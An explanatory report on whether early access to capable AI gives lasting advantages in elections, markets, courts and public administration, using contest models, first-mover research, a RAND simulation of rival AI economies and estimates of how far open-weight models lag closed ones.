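# Do early adopters of capable AI gain lasting advantages in elections, markets, courts and public administration?

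## What counts as a lasting advantage from early AI use?

Some people and organisations get access to artificial intelligence (AI) systems before others, and some learn to use them sooner than their rivals. Economists and political scientists studied head starts long before AI. They asked, for instance, whether the first firm in a new market keeps its customers, or whether a party that wins one election can win the next more easily. The same question now arises wherever people use AI to compete, such as for an office, a customer, a court judgment or a public grant. An early user may gain a great deal for a while and lose all of it once everyone else catches up.

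Suppose two candidates, Rivera and Cole, are running for the same legislative seat. They have equal money, equally good staff and equal support in the polls, so each has an even chance of winning. Rivera's campaign gets a capable AI system a year before election day. Cole's campaign gets the same system a year later, when the election is over.

Early AI use could improve how Rivera's campaign performs, change who wins, and bring a benefit that survives once Cole has the same system, but each of the first two can happen without the next. Her staff may write leaflets faster, answer more letters and find errors in their voter lists, all of which an observer could measure within weeks. These improvements may not change who wins, since voters can ignore a leaflet however quickly someone wrote it. At the next election, when both campaigns write at the same speed, Rivera may be back to an even chance,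 or she may still be ahead because she now holds the seat.

By late 2026 AI systems could do a good deal of routine office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, researching online, analysing data, building websites and testing software. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two best. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A campaign or law firm that uses such a system can therefore save much labour, but it still needs people who know how to direct the system and check the results.

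### Access and uptake

Access means being able to obtain an AI system of a given capability at an affordable price and on acceptable terms. Uptake means using an available system in real work. Before the election, Cole lacks access. If he had bought the system on the same day as Rivera but left it to one intern, he would have had access but almost no uptake, and Rivera would still have been ahead.

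People with equal access to AI can differ widely in how they use it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared people who pay for the same ChatGPT plan by how much reasoning the model did for them. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Among active users of the paid business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used the reasoning feature. OpenAI has a commercial interest in heavier use. Its figures are enough to show that subscribing doesn't always lead to habitual use, but they don't measure whether users benefited.

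Access can also differ between users who are equally skilled and keen. As Axios reported in *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), OpenAI first offered its Sol model only to trusted partners and selected organisations. In July 2026 Anthropic still limited Mythos, a more powerful sibling of its Fable model, to a small number of organisations. Two campaigns could train their staff the same way and use AI for the same tasks and hours, but one would still have the better tool if it belonged to the preview group. Governments affect access too. US export controls took Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026, so even its most expert users lost access.

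*Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) treats access and effective use as successive sources of advantage. In its account, organisations gained an edge from scarce access until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Tools then became available to virtually anyone, and the edge moved to those who deployed them well. This account fits ordinary office software better than the restricted models that Axios describes, for which access was still scarce in mid-2026. The source of a lead affects how long it might last. Rivals without access have to wait for a release or a lower price, while rivals without uptake have to train people and reorganise work even after they buy the tools.

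Diffusion, the spread of a technology and the know-how to use it from first users to rivals, has often taken decades. Anthropic (2025), in a report on where and how people use its models, notes that electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, and that personal computers took 20 years from their first mass-market model to reach most American homes. AI took two years to reach adoption rates that the internet reached in about five, although early use is concentrated in a few regions and a few kinds of task. Even when a technology is widely adopted, people can be slow to learn how to use it well. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, according to Axios, most often to look up basic information.

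### Contests and shared gains

A contest is a competition whose outcome depends on performance relative to rivals, so the odds stay the same if everyone improves equally. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, defines contests slightly more widely, as situations in which several agents spend effort or money to win a prize. Its examples include elections, litigation, lobbying and competition for public contracts. Economists describe all of these with a contest success function, which gives each contestant's probability of winning based on everyone's efforts. The probability rises with a contestant's own effort and falls with the effort of any rival. A contestant's expected gain is that probability multiplied by the value of the prize, minus the cost of the effort.

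One simple rule of this type makes each candidate's chance equal to her share of the total effort:

Rivera's chance = Rivera's effort ÷ (Rivera's effort + Cole's effort)

If both campaigns produce 100 units of effective effort, Rivera's chance of winning is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. If AI then makes her campaign 50% more productive, her chance rises to 150 ÷ 250, or 60%. When Cole's campaign makes the same improvement, her chance falls back to 150 ÷ 300, or 50%. The same thing happens when the candidates start at different levels. If Rivera starts with 120 units and Cole with 80, her chance is 60%, and it is still 60% once both have improved by 50%, to 180 and 120.

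The result depends on what "equal improvement" means. If the outcome depends on the absolute gap between two efforts, raising both by half would widen a gap of 40 units to 60, which would help the stronger side. A tool may also help a poor writer more than a good one. In either case, the gains are unequal by the measure that decides the contest, so the odds can change even though both sides have the same system.

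A gain that doesn't change the odds of winning may still be worth having. Voters may receive clearer answers to their letters, and judges may read better briefs. But the contestants can end up worse off. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses the example of a military arms race, in which two nations both buy more weapons, neither becomes more secure, and both have less to spend at home. If each campaign pays $50,000 for its AI system, each has the same chance of winning as before and $50,000 less. Yet Cole cannot sensibly refuse to buy, because in the arithmetic above his chance without the system is only 40%.

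### Leads that last and winnings that last

A technology lead is how far one competitor is ahead of its rivals in AI capability or effective use at a given moment. A lasting advantage is a better competitive position that remains after rivals have had time to obtain the same technology and learn to use it. Management research has a similar concept. TheoryHub, an online resource on academic theories, credits Barney (1991) with defining a competitive advantage that remains even though other firms try to copy it.

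Rivera could stay ahead of Cole for years in two ways. Her campaign might keep renewing its lead, so that whenever Cole obtains this year's system, she already has next year's. Her better odds would then depend on the gap, and would disappear in the first election both sides fought with the same tools. Alternatively, she might win a seat in the legislature and hold it until the end of her term, even if Cole caught up within a week of the election. This second way is conversion, which means turning a temporary technology lead into something durable, such as an office, a legal precedent, capital, customers or a favourable rule.

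Researchers have measured part of the advantage that holding office brings. *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (2014) compared parties that narrowly won a seat in the US House of Representatives or a state legislature with parties that narrowly lost one. Such parties should be alike in most other respects, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of winning. Holding the seat raised the party's share of campaign donations by 20 to 25 percentage points. The study is not about AI, but whatever decides a close race, the winner enters the next one with more money.

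The same division appears in market research on first mover advantage, the benefit a firm gains from entering a new market early. In the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, Lieberman names four market characteristics, at least one of which must be present for the benefit to last. One is technology that the pioneer can keep to itself, which preserves its technological lead. The other three let the pioneer convert its early lead into a different advantage. It may take scarce resources before anyone else, win customers who would find it costly to switch, or own the product that people choose because others already use it (a network effect). Lieberman adds that a firm has trouble keeping a purely technological lead where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog it.

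Whether early gains last also depends on how a contest counts past wins, which theorists study with formal models of head starts. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), for example, a player can build early success into a persistent advantage when past wins count for a long time, but a leader can lose the lead abruptly when the contest requires consecutive wins.

### What a first measurement leaves open

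If a researcher visits both campaigns a month before the election and finds that Rivera's staff answer twice as many letters as Cole's, at least three outcomes are possible: Cole catches up and the next race is even, Cole catches up but still faces a better-funded incumbent, or Cole never catches up. A study that ends with that visit cannot distinguish between these outcomes, so it cannot show whether the advantage will last.

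A first measurement that showed no improvement would be more informative, because Rivera would then have gained nothing from early use that she could turn into a lasting advantage, except perhaps some practice with the system.

Finding out whether AI changes who wins is harder than counting letters. Rivera had an even chance of winning without AI, so her victory is weak evidence that it helped. By the usual statistical conventions, a researcher would need about 200 races like hers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the chance of winning. To study persistence, the researcher would also have to establish when the rivals obtained the system and when they had learned to use it, then compare positions again after that. If the comparison comes too early, the researcher will mistake slow diffusion for a lasting advantage.

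Research on early market entry has further problems that apply equally to early AI use. Lieberman points out that many studies record market share or survival instead of profit, the outcome of interest, because profit is harder to measure. Records may go back only to the first firm that succeeded and omit earlier pioneers that failed, which makes early entry look safer than it was. A pioneer may also owe its success to skills it had before it entered. Similarly, a campaign that adopts a new AI system a year before its rivals probably has an unusually capable staff, who might have won without the system.

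Claims about early AI users often skip these steps. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that people who become expert at applying AI in a particular field may gain abilities that others cannot easily match. That is plausible, but testing whether the advantage lasts would require following the early experts and the slower learners until the slower group had had a fair chance to learn.

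### Elections, markets, courts and public administration

Candidates and parties compete for votes and office, firms and traders for customers and profit, and litigants for a judgment. Public administration covers the grants, permits, benefits and rules that officials decide on, and it is only partly a contest. Applicants for a fixed research budget are rivals, but when the law owes a benefit to everyone who qualifies, one claimant can receive it without any loss to another. The four settings differ in ways that affect how long an early gain might last.

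| Institution | How often the contest recurs | What a winner carries forward | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Every few years, usually on a fixed calendar | Office for a full term, donors, a familiar name | Legislators, who are themselves past winners |
| Markets | Continuously, with each sale or trade | Capital, customers, data | Legislatures and regulators; large platforms within their own marketplaces |
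| Courts | Usually once per dispute, apart from appeals, though some parties return with similar cases | The judgment, and sometimes a precedent | Judges and legislatures |
| Public administration | From yearly grant rounds to a single decision on a rule | The grant, permit or rule, and a track record | The agency, within limits set by law |

How often a contest takes place can by itself decide whether a short lead matters. A one-year lead gives a trader about 250 trading days to profit from it. If a seat is contested every four years, a one-year lead that begins at a random time has only a one-in-four chance of including an election. But a candidate who happens to be ahead in an election year keeps the seat for the next four years, while a trader's rivals can start winning back business as soon as they catch up.

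The reward for a small advantage also differs between markets and elections. Pierson (2000) observes in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that a market usually has room for many firms, whereas finishing second in politics may count for little. A small improvement in performance might therefore move a few customers from one shop to another, but in a tied election it could win the office.

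Pierson also expects early outcomes to be harder to reverse in politics than in markets. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that markets seldom stay with an inferior choice for long, since investors can profit by backing a better one. Pierson grants that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing products and technologies. But he replies that nobody can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital to build one. He adds that voters take part only occasionally and have trouble tracing results to their causes, and that most policies last a long time once in force. He allows that competition explains some important parts of politics, including elections, so his argument applies more strongly to what winners do in office than to the elections themselves.

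The sharpest difference between elections and the other settings is that election winners can use political authority to change the rules in their own favour. Pierson argues that small differences in resources may then widen dramatically over time. *Incumbency advantage*, a study of national elections worldwide since 1945, measures how much winning an election raises the probability of staying in office, by whatever means, beyond the scheduled end of the term. It uses this measure because incumbents may determine whether a competitive election takes place at all. Winners elsewhere have less power over the rules. A litigant may obtain a precedent but does not write the rules of procedure, and a successful grant applicant does not choose next year's criteria. A firm that wants a favourable law has to persuade a legislature. If a company persuades an agency to adopt a favourable rule, though,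 it changes the terms for its rivals too, including those that later obtain the same AI.

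## When does a head start grow, and when does it fade?

Two forces act on Rivera's lead once her campaign has a better AI system than Cole's. Cole closes the gap as he buys the same tools and his staff learn to use them. Rivera may widen it, because a campaign that uses AI every day gets better at using it, and may raise money that pays for more. One equation puts the two forces together:

change in the gap per year = (feedback − catch-up) × gap

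A head start grows when feedback, the rate at which a lead adds to itself, is greater than catch-up, the rate at which rivals close it. The lead then compounds, because each year's advantage provides the means to gain a larger one the next year. If catch-up is greater, the lead shrinks by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose rivals catch up at a rate of 0.5 a year. Without feedback, the gap halves in about 1.4 years (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.5). With feedback of 0.3, the gap closes at a net rate of 0.2 and takes about 3.5 years to halve. With feedback of 0.6, it grows at a net rate of 0.1 and doubles in about 7 years. These round numbers are illustrative, and how fast rivals actually catch up in AI has to be measured.

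US House elections take place every two years. By the next one, Rivera would have 37% of her original lead without feedback, 67% with feedback of 0.3, and 122% with feedback of 0.6. So a fading lead can still matter in the next race, or even the one after. A compounding lead may be hard to recognise at first, because it would grow by only about a fifth between one election and the next.

The equation leaves out any lead that Rivera gains from outside, such as through early access to each new model. Suppose that access adds 10 points a year to her gap, while net catch-up shrinks the gap at a continuous rate of 50% a year. The gap then settles at 20 points, where catch-up removes 10 points a year and cancels the gain. She could stay 20 points ahead for a decade without any compounding. If the early access stopped, her lead would halve every 1.4 years.

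### From a lead to a chance of winning

How much a given lead matters depends on the contest. The share-of-effort rule for Rivera and Cole is the simplest case of a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the pursuit of favours from government. If R and C are the two campaigns' effective efforts, then

Rivera's chance = R^r ÷ (R^r + C^r)

The exponent r measures how far effort, rather than luck, decides the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that the contest approaches a pure lottery as r falls towards zero, and that the side with the higher effort is certain to win as r becomes very large. If Rivera has a 20% edge in effort, her chance of winning is 54.5% when r is 1. When r is 5, her odds are 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5 to 1, so her chance is about 71%.

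If Cole then matches the improvement, the odds return to even, whatever the value of r. So a contest that strongly rewards skill makes a lead more valuable while it exists, but does not make the lead last longer.

Combining the two formulas gives Rivera's chance at the next election, two years after she had a 20% edge. (The calculation measures the gap as the logarithm of R ÷ C, and catch-up is 0.5 a year throughout.)

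| Feedback per year | Share of the gap left after two years | Rivera's chance, r = 1 | Rivera's chance, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 53.1% | 64.8% |
| 0.6 | 122% | 55.5% | 75.3% |

After two years, the difference between a fading and a growing lead is less than four percentage points when luck plays a large part, but 17 points when effort decides most of the outcome.

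One variant of the formula changes what happens when Cole catches up. Economists who model campaigns and lawsuits often give one side's effort extra weight, using a constant multiplier, to represent an edge that doesn't come from effort. If holding the seat makes Rivera's effort count one and a half times as much, she has a 60% chance even when both campaigns work equally well. The multiplier represents conversion because it remains after the technology lead has gone. To get back to even odds, Cole would need 50% more effort than Rivera when r is 1 but only about 8% more when r is 5, so an office or a reputation protects its holder less where performance counts for more.

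The other variant allows for a contest that nobody wins, such as a race to patent something that no firm manages to invent. If two firms each put in one unit of effort and the chance of failure also counts as one unit, each firm has a one in three probability of winning. If both double their effort, that probability rises to two in five, so equal improvement helps both sides.

### What widens the gap and what closes it

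Feedback and catch-up each include many separate processes, most of which business researchers have studied in firms that enter a new market first. In *First Movers Advantages*, Montgomery and Lieberman (1988) weigh the benefits of going first against four drawbacks. Followers can use what the pioneer has paid for, and they can wait until there is less uncertainty. A new technology may give them another way to enter the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt.

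Learning by use is the most direct source of feedback for an early AI user. Staff find out which tasks the system does well, and their work produces data that can improve later results. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) cites surveys in which learning and lead time typically mattered more than patents. But know-how also spreads to rivals. If Rivera's AI specialist joins Cole's campaign, Cole gets much of what Rivera's staff spent a year learning. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) lists staff mobility, publications and reverse engineering among the ways know-how spreads, and reports that detailed information about new products and processes tended to reach rivals within a year. In 39 chemical industries, later firms could enter despite strong learning-curve effects because production know-how had spread.

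A leader can also compound its advantage by reinvesting its profits. Samsung earned high profits on memory chips at the start of each product generation, before competitors arrived, and spent them on being first with the next. But followers usually have lower costs. The research that Lieberman and Montgomery review found that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs, and that rivals had copied 60% of these innovations within four years. At a steady rate of copying, half would have been copied after about three years. Falling prices also help followers. If the price of an AI system halves in a year, Cole pays $25,000 for what cost Rivera $50,000 and can spend the difference on staff.

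Lock-in protects a leader even when rivals offer something equally good. Among US money market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first fund of a new type averaged a 29% market share, against 19% for the second and 6% for the third. In the Norwegian city of Trondheim, early discount grocery chains kept an advantage over later ones whose shops were essentially similar. Newer technology can remove this protection. The Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer but failed when personal computers replaced minicomputers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that European pioneers of second-generation mobile networks lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

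A pioneer also makes mistakes that others can avoid. Early entrants have to guess what customers will want and may build up the wrong skills and equipment, while a follower can wait until most buyers have settled on one design. Moving early can also fail when a technology's complements, the other things a user needs to benefit from it, aren't ready. Makers of chip-printing machines who entered a new product generation early were unsuccessful when the materials the machines required still had technical problems. A campaign may have the same problem if it buys an AI system before its voter records are in order.

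Rule-setting rarely appears in this research, but Pierson's argument about public authority suggests that it may be the strongest of these mechanisms in politics. A winner who can change the law can directly change how fast rivals catch up, for example by restricting which tools they may buy.

On balance, the market evidence suggests that later entrants catch up, but slowly. In their 1998 reappraisal, Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that first-mover advantages fade over time but are larger when competitors take longer to enter. In one large database of businesses, pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. The average delay before a rival entered the market for a major new product fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

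The answer depends heavily on how a study selects and measures its cases. The reappraisal describes an analysis of 90 published tests, which identified four methods that might favour pioneers, such as measuring success by market share. A test that used none of these methods had an 8% chance of finding that pioneering was positively related to performance, compared with 99% for a test that used all four. A historical study of 36 product categories, which tried to include pioneers that had disappeared, found that 47% of pioneers failed and that the median pioneer led its market for five years. Lieberman and Montgomery question some of that study's classifications, such as its treatment of Xerox as a late entrant to copying. But Lieberman has also become more doubtful about pioneers' advantages, and he told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

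### A model of two rival economies

Most of that evidence predates AI, and some economists doubt that it applies to a technology that could speed up its own development. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models whether a lead lasts between two rival economic blocs that both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human worker can. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. This is narrower than a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let its holder dominate the world politically.

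The model follows three gaps between leader and follower. The technology gap, x, concerns how good each bloc's AI is. The deployment gap, z, concerns how widely each economy uses it, and the hardware gap, h, concerns the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. Each is a difference in logarithms, so zero means parity. Once the initial head start has passed, the gaps change each year as follows:

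change in x = λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ρx + λ₂z − τ × (the amount, if any, by which z exceeds h)

change in h = μy + λ₃h

The three λ terms are own-gap rates, meaning that each is the "feedback minus catch-up" of the one-line equation for one gap taken alone. The other terms connect the gaps. Wider use improves the technology at rate β, as people and systems learn from experience, and better technology leads to wider use at rate ρ. If use runs ahead of the available hardware, the τ term pulls it back. The income gap is y, and μ is the rate at which a richer bloc turns its extra income into extra hardware.

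During the head start, each equation also includes a constant term that favours the leader. This term lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.

The model has four cases, which depend on whether hardware limits the use of AI and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits use |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | Technology and use reinforce each other directly | Income pays for hardware, which allows more use and so more learning |
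| Capital adjusts slowly | The same loop decides whether the lead grows, but the income gap opens more slowly | The hardware loop operates with delays, because capital also takes time to build up |

### When the lead grows

With enough hardware and fast capital, the first two equations form a closed pair:

change in x = λ₁x + βz

change in z = ρx + λ₂z

To find out whether the lead grows, suppose that both gaps change at the same proportional rate, s. The first equation then becomes (s − λ₁)x = βz, and the second becomes (s − λ₂)z = ρx. Multiplying the two together removes x and z:

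(s − λ₁)(s − λ₂) = βρ

This is a quadratic equation in s, with two solutions. The solutions add up to λ₁ + λ₂, and their product is λ₁λ₂ − βρ. The lead fades only if both are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Sytsma states the same two conditions in matrix form, as a negative trace and a positive determinant. His Appendix A extends them to the case where capital adjusts slowly and there is enough hardware. Because the third rate that capital adds is always negative, slow investment can delay the income gap but can't prevent it.

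With own-gap rates of −0.3 for technology and −0.2 for deployment, each gap would close in isolation. The product of these rates is 0.06. If the cross-feedbacks β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is below 0.06, so the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though neither gap reinforces itself. It grows because better technology brings wider use, and wider use improves the technology, faster than the follower can catch up on either.

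The conditions show whether a lead grows or fades, but not how fast. In the fading example, the slower rate from the quadratic is about −0.044 a year, so the lead eventually takes around 16 years to halve. In the growing example, the lead takes about 13 years to double. The two would look much alike to an opponent facing the leader over a decade. A party whose lead fades at this rate could fight eight House elections before losing half of it.

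When hardware limits use, the important loop runs from income to hardware to use and back to technology. With fast capital, if λ₁ and λ₃ + μ are both negative, the lead grows when βμ exceeds λ₁(λ₃ + μ). Suppose the own-gap rates for technology (λ₁) and hardware (λ₃) are both −0.3. If the investment response, μ, is 0.1, the highest value Sytsma considers, the lead grows only if β is above 0.6. If μ is 0.003, the lowest value, no β in his range is large enough. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back or protect it, depending on how much of its extra income it spends on hardware.

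### What the simulations found

Nobody knows these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which implies that it grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining runs, more than a quarter, also met the definition of a decisive advantage, but on average the leader's income was only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

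A longer head start made the gap larger but no more likely to grow. With fast capital, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached the 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share in which the lead faded stayed close to 20%. The same is true of the one-line equation, in which the starting gap affects the size of the lead at any later time, but only the rates determine whether it grows.

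In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, the technology gap was self-reinforcing (λ₁ above zero), because better AI helped to build better AI. These runs took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. Of the other 82 runs, which tended to take longer, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. Only two depended purely on the loop between technology and use, partly because hardware tends to limit growth in use.

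These shares depend as much on the ranges Sytsma chose as on anything known about AI. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight began with a self-reinforcing technology gap. He drew the cross-feedbacks, β and ρ, from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that neither has an empirical precedent. Even with the fastest catch-up in his ranges, −0.30 for technology and −0.36 for deployment, the product λ₁λ₂ is only 0.108. Cross-feedbacks at the midpoint of their range, 0.5 each, have a larger product, 0.25, so the lead would still grow wherever there was enough hardware. The simulations are good evidence about which mechanisms can produce runaway leads, but the fraction of runs that diverged is not an estimate of how likely a runaway lead is.

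### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after falling behind. He restarted each run that had ended in a 100-fold gap from the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and changed some of the rates. One set of changes, "full-stack denial", represents restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure, and another, "ecosystem containment", represents measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of restarted runs that stayed below the 100-fold gap until year 20.

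| Policy and strength | Technology gap self-reinforcing | Technology gap not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works poorly against self-reinforcing technology because it slows the growth too little. Even the strong version lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so a technology gap that had been growing by 0.30 a year on its own would still grow by 0.24. Where the lead depends on reinvestment, the same policy weakens several links in the loop at once and can push the lead back towards fading. The percentages in the right-hand column come from only about 80 runs.

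Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. His results support this most strongly for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented about 25% of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, but far fewer if it began late. Without self-reinforcement, delay reduced the effect of weak and medium denial, but strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points. A follower that can act forcefully may therefore have some time to find out what kind of lead it faces.

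### From economic blocs to parties and firms

The most important assumption in the model is that AI can fully replace human labour, so extra deployment always adds to output and a shortage of workers never holds the leader back. When Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix, a decisive advantage remains possible, but its timing and size change. While people still do much of the work, as lawyers, organisers and officials using AI do in 2026, wider use of AI adds less to income, which weakens every feedback loop that depends on deployment.

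The model's rates are also constant, so a growing gap grows without limit. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap could instead settle at a large but finite size. He leaves out alliances and institutional responses, and he assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend.

The actors are whole economies, which build their own AI and pay for their own data centres. A political party or an ordinary firm usually rents AI from a supplier that also serves its rivals. It may use the AI better than they do, but using it doesn't normally give it a better model than they can rent. The mechanism behind 96% of the 100-fold gaps is therefore mostly absent among users of AI, although it may operate among the companies that develop it. The hardware gap is also small if both sides can rent the same computing power.

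The interaction between separate feedbacks does carry over. Rivera's staff may use AI more because they are good at it, and get better at it by using it more. If she wins, the donations she receives in office can pay for both. Her lead could grow even though Cole was catching up in skill and use, as in the example with cross-feedbacks of 0.3. Reinvestment also carries over, though more readily to a profitable firm than to a campaign that spends its money by election day.

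The size of the simulated gaps does not carry over to elections, because a candidate who starts with an even chance of winning can at most double it. Campaigns also differ from economic production because they depend on voters, whom AI cannot replace even if it replaces the staff who write leaflets. Parties or firms that fall behind may also catch up faster, since staff can move between them more easily than between hostile blocs. If the supplier improves its product with what it learns from Rivera's campaign, Cole can rent the improved version.

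## How fast does new AI capability reach rivals?

In the example of Rivera and Cole, a lead without feedback halved in about 1.4 years. AI developers catch up with one another faster. In December 2026, the best downloadable model scored about as high as the best public models had three months earlier. But a new capability goes through several stages before it helps someone like Cole. A laboratory first has a model to itself, then sells it to selected customers or to everyone. Other developers match it, the price of the capability falls, and people learn to use it well. Researchers have dated the middle stages fairly closely, but know much less about the first and the last.

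### From the laboratory to the first customers

Outsiders rarely learn when a laboratory first had a new model working, so they can't tell how long the laboratory had it before anyone else. It is easier to date the move from selected customers to wider availability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to a group of organisations that secure critical software. In October, Anthropic invited other security teams to apply for a later version (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The original group therefore had a head start of about six months over those teams.

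Some of these organisations reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Both companies have a commercial interest in such results, but early access is clearly useful when whoever finds a flaw first can repair or exploit it.

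Anthropic now sells the same underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word.

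Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers security applicants three tiers of access. Individual researchers can apply for the defensive tier, but only organisations can apply for the tier covering simulated attacks, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Higher tiers block fewer requests and require stricter identity and security checks. All participants must agree to data retention. Since 30 November, security teams in the US public sector have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service. Organisations doing general software or knowledge work have no route to Mythos, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

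An election campaign or a law firm therefore can't get Mythos, but it loses little, because Fable is the same model for writing leaflets or legal briefs.

The US government order of 12 June 2026 that took Fable offline over national security risks also covered Mythos 5. Two weeks later, officials let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The general-purpose Fable 5 was still restricted at that point, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). For several days, only organisations on an official list could use Anthropic's best technology.

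### From the best closed model to the best open one

If a developer or a government blocks access to a closed model, people can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw these models once copies circulate. A restriction can therefore keep a capability from determined rivals only until open models catch up with closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models trail closed ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open model, the lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had matched or beaten its score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag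 had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models' lag behind closed ones is shortest on the day a better open model is released, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi's weights became public, and on 3 December Kimi scored 337 points to Fable's 368. A campaign that always rents the best closed model would therefore stay some months ahead of one that uses only open models, even if its advantage didn't compound.

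For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag about twice as long. Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the blog post *How far behind are open models?* and from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

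| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
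| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the difference between Raschka's figure and Barry's comes from Barry's focus on cybersecurity. Epoch AI published both Barry's estimate and the four-month estimate for general capability, so the lag is two or three months longer for cybersecurity even when the same organisation measures both. Barry also tested an earlier model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so a restricted model such as Mythos can't lengthen the lag he measures.

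The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. By Raschka's index, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, a gap that dates back to OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o that May. On the tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o's launch.

### What a benchmark lag leaves out

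Open models look better on tests that their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was about four months longer on those with private questions. A developer can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, without making it equally good at other work. A single test can therefore mislead. In Zhipu AI's own results, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a public test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Barry's wider index placed GLM-5.3 half a year behind the best closed models.

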